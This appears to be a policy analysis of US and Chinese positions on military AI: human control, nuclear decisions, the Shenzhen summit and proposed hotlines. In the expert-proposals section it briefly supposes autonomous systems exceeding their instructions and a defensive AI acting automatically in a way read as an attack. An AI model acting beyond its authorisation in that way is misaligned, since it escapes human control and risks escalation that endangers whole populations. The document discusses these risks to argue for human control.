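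The United States answers the small-circle charge by saying that anyone may join. "We are open to engagement with any country that is interested in joining us," Bonnie Jenkins said in The Hague, in a remark that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN also reported. The list of endorsers partly supports her. Most are American allies or partners, but the list also includes Libya and Malawi, which are hardly part of an inner circle. The charge is more persuasive as a complaint about authorship. The United States wrote the first version alone and modelled parts of it on Pentagon policy, so a country that joined later was accepting a framework that its main sponsor already used at home. For a rival power, that is a real political disadvantage, even if each measure is sensible.

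Jin's argument fits the A Coruña declaration poorly. The declaration was not an American project, and the United States did not join it either. It was also non-binding, so it was not one of the "binding international rules" that Jin says Washington refused to sign.

Jin writes that Beijing did not sign because the phrase "responsible use" is vague, nothing in the text offsets the lead of countries that started early, and China, which is catching up quickly, needs "strategic space" to develop and deploy its own systems. The last reason is much the same motive that Jin condemns in the United States. Jin also thinks the declaration was too general to be worth signing, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that it would constrain China. No Chinese official has publicly adopted these explanations, and they are best read as one journalist's view in a party newspaper.

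Not everyone in China insists on waiting for a global agreement. At an event in Beijing in the summer of 2026, Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current climate. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, thought China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should take the lead in making the rules and not wait for Europe. Chinese diplomats avoid drawing that conclusion in public.

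## How far the US and Chinese positions agree

If China and the United States tried to write the rules together, as Zhou suggests, they would start with much in common. Their officials use similar language about the law, human control and accountability, and both governments have affirmed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But they differ on what counts as human control, and they are openly at odds over military advantage.

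### The positions compared

| Subject | United States | China | How they compare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanitarian law | The declaration requires compliance and suggests legal reviews; Trump's 2026 memorandum mentions only "applicable laws" | Any use of autonomous weapons must comply | Words match, though the newer American wording is looser |
| Human control | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Weapons must always remain under human control | Similar words, different tests |
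| Testing | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life, plus senior review of autonomous weapons | General calls for reliability and for managing systems by risk | Similar aim, far more public detail from the United States |
| Accountability | Humans remain responsible | Humans remain responsible | Both supported the same sentence in The Hague |
| Nuclear decisions | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Identical words since November 2024 |
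| Limits on development | None; the United States should keep its lead | No state should seek absolute advantage, but a ban should cover only the use of certain weapons | Conflict over advantage; neither would stop armies building |

The agreement on humanitarian law requires little new of either side, because that law already binds both. China must also review new weapons for legality because it is a party to the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified that treaty and reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy.

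Agreement on testing is easier to document for civilian AI than for weapons. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including the reliability of AI systems and openness about how they work. But the paper covers general AI policy, and it uses documents collected in April 2024, before Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on AI, an important part of the American material.

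Of the subjects that the US and China describe in similar words, they differ most on human control. A commander can meet the Pentagon's standard before launch by choosing the area, the type of target and the moment. China's standard also requires that people can suspend the weapon at any time, so a radar-hunting munition would no longer meet it once the enemy jammed the recall link. An American commander could still argue that the launch involved enough human judgment. The Chinese wording is therefore stricter, but Chinese practice may not be, since China has published no procedure for applying the standard.

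Specialists have known for years that the two sides may mean different things by the same terms. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to the introduction to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American and Chinese teams wrote separate, parallel glossaries so that each could see what the other meant. The teams have not merged them. *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, said that the two sides still had no agreed glossary, and that Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control" but the term was missing from the American vocabulary.

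The United States and China use identical words on nuclear weapons, but those words cover less than the clause that the United States proposed in February 2023 and later dropped. That clause applied to the actions that inform a decision as well as to the decision itself. For example, an AI system might analyse satellite and radar data and report that a missile attack has begun. If a president then decides whether to retaliate, a human has controlled the decision, even if the warning was false and the president had only minutes to question it. The February clause would also have required people to stay involved in producing the warning. China has accepted the narrow version but has never endorsed the broad one, which the Seoul Blueprint for Action revived. This could be one reason why China did not endorse the Blueprint, though no Chinese official is known to have given it.

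The two countries conflict most sharply over military advantage, which Chinese diplomats ask states not to seek and American officials openly say they want. The day after the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American AI labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. The Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips that week. Chinese diplomats have complained about such barriers since 2021.

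China also cares about winning. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" with China's latest five-year plan, which aims for leadership in science and technology.

### Official talks from 2023 to 2026

On 11 November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping were about to pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons such as drones and out of the control of nuclear warheads. When they met near San Francisco four days later, they made no such pledge and agreed only that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI.

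Those talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials. The meeting was supposed to cover military uses of AI but drifted into politics and trade.

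The nuclear pledge came a year later than the newspaper had predicted. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting. The White House added that the leaders wanted to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which is close to the language of Xi's 2023 governance initiative.

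This statement is the most important thing the two countries have agreed on about military AI, but people often overstate it. Siddiqui and colleagues call it an agreement on "preventing AI control over nuclear weapons decisions". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was never a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. In their view, each government already thought the policy sensible, and the two negotiated only when and where to say so. The statement also included no means of verification. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposed that Trump and Xi ask their governments to work out how to implement and verify it, and extend it to other nuclear powers.

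AI was a minor subject during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and neither government's summary mentioned the competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The visit did restart the official talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. His colleague Lin Jian repeated in July that China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

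The new dialogue has a different purpose from the Geneva talks. Bessent said it was about best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Both governments had reason to worry about criminals and terrorists with such tools, and they could discuss that threat without discussing their own drones.

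During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold the next round of the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. By 12 November the governments were still developing the incident channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described it as covering serious incidents with each country's most advanced models, and mentioned a plan to exchange methods of testing them. If that description is right, the channel probably would not cover an accident with an ordinary military drone.

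Lonergan argues that the September measures are not arms control, because they limit nothing and include no verification or enforcement. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to make accidents and misunderstandings less dangerous. The Political Declaration could be described in much the same way. The difference is that China helped negotiate the September measures.

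The two governments used different names for the dialogue they had agreed to hold. The US announced it as the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for the technology, and China announced it as the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage from each announcement, and the two are otherwise almost the same. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", CBS News reported, but the Chinese government continued to write "AI".

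### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an important agreement on military AI. AsiaOne quotes him putting it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
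- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The broadest of these rules would require a person to take part whenever an AI system chose a target. The narrowest would let a general order an offensive and then leave thousands of individual strikes to machines, because a human was involved in launching the operation. An army is unlikely to start a major operation without a human order, so that rule would change almost nothing. Bessent also spoke of human "involvement", which is weaker than control, since someone who approves a machine's recommendation after a glance is involved but may have little control over the decision.

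The Chinese account is much shorter on this subject. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention military use. It presents the sentence as Xi's own remark, not as an agreement between the leaders. That seems deliberate, because the article does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. Its summary of Trump's remarks does not mention AI.

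Press accounts at the time did not settle whether Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for cooperation on safety. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, took the agreement as fact but noted that neither side had explained how it would work. As of early December, no White House text on the agreement and no later Chinese confirmation of it is known.

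Bessent's claim is still plausible. Xi's sentence covers all AI, including military AI, and Chinese diplomats have said for years that weapons must remain under human control. The leaders may well have discussed military AI and agreed. But both governments put the 2024 nuclear pledge in writing, whereas this time only Bessent has described an agreement, in a television interview, and he gave three versions of it. Until one of the governments publishes a text, the Shenzhen meeting adds little to the Lima statement.

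### What American and Chinese experts proposed

Two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had published more precise ideas that September. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai each proposed steps the two countries could take, and their proposals partly overlap.

Sisson's main concern is cyberattacks. She argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental.

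Jiang would add explicit red lines to stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use it to justify different degrees of autonomy. Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen agreement show why a shared definition would be useful.

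Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the situation he has in mind. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on its networks, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. A government could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

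A new hotline faces a serious practical objection. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned whether the existing military hotline is useful, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the balloon in February 2023. She believes nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". In the scenarios that worry the experts, leaders would have only minutes to respond, so a new hotline would help only if China also allowed someone junior to answer it.

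In July, MacCarthy and Schonander argued that the two sides should use the official dialogue to exchange technical practices and not try to produce red lines or shared norms, at least until they trust each other more. Other specialists are less cautious about the agenda. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao, writing from Tsinghua, thinks the governments need to discuss how to maintain human control, and suggests starting with a ranking of risks that Sisson proposed.

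Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The September agreement on an incident channel came about two weeks after they were published and resembles the hotline Jiang proposed. But American officials had been preparing their own plan, and there is no evidence that they took the idea from him. In China, the obvious office to handle such proposals is the foreign ministry's arms control department, whose formal responsibilities include AI. In Washington, the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share the work.

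### Three explanations for the missing endorsement

This record can be used to test the usual explanations for China's absence from the Political Declaration. Some people think the two countries' norms are diverging, and others think China objects to who wrote the text and where it was written. Non-binding texts may also reveal little about what any government intends. The people who come closest to holding these views were mostly discussing something else, so none of them has defended an explanation in full.

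The State Department suggested a divergence in 2023 when it called China's policies opaque, and it had some grounds for this on approval rules for autonomous weapons. But the Lima statement and almost everything Chinese diplomats have said since 2018 are inconsistent with a Chinese objection to human control itself. China's public position has hardly changed since 2021, while the United States has changed its position considerably since 2024, voting against UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons and staying out of the A Coruña declaration. If the two countries' norms are diverging, most of the recent change has been American, and it came too late to explain a decision China made in 2023.

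Jin Liang of the Beijing Daily comes closest to blaming China's absence on who wrote the text and where it was launched, complaining that Washington builds "small-circle" rules. This fits the declaration well, since it was an American text launched outside the UN. It does not explain why China also stayed out at the Seoul summit, where the text was not Washington's own. The forum cannot be the whole explanation either, because China had supported the Call to Action at the previous summit in the same series.

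China supported the vague Call to Action but stayed out of the three more specific texts. It may therefore accept general principles from almost anyone but avoid detailed commitments that it did not help to write. This explanation fits all four texts, but four cases are not many, and under the opt-out rule in The Hague, China may have supported the Call to Action simply by not opting out.

MacCarthy and Schonander provide the best argument for reading little into such texts. If governments affirm only what they already intend to do, an affirmation is mainly evidence about diplomacy. Lauren Kahn's view that everyone would agree to the declaration's measures supports this argument, as does American behaviour. The United States still formally endorses the declaration, but its officials no longer mention it, and neither it nor China endorsed the text in A Coruña. Anyone who treats a missing endorsement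 as proof of bad intentions would have to conclude the same about the United States.

Even so, governments would not hesitate over these texts if they were completely empty. Yasmin Afina saw countries hold back in A Coruña because the policies had become more concrete, although the text was not legally binding. A government's response to a detailed text therefore reveals more about its position than its response to a vague one. The Political Declaration falls somewhere in between, with ten practical measures but no way for others to check that states follow them.
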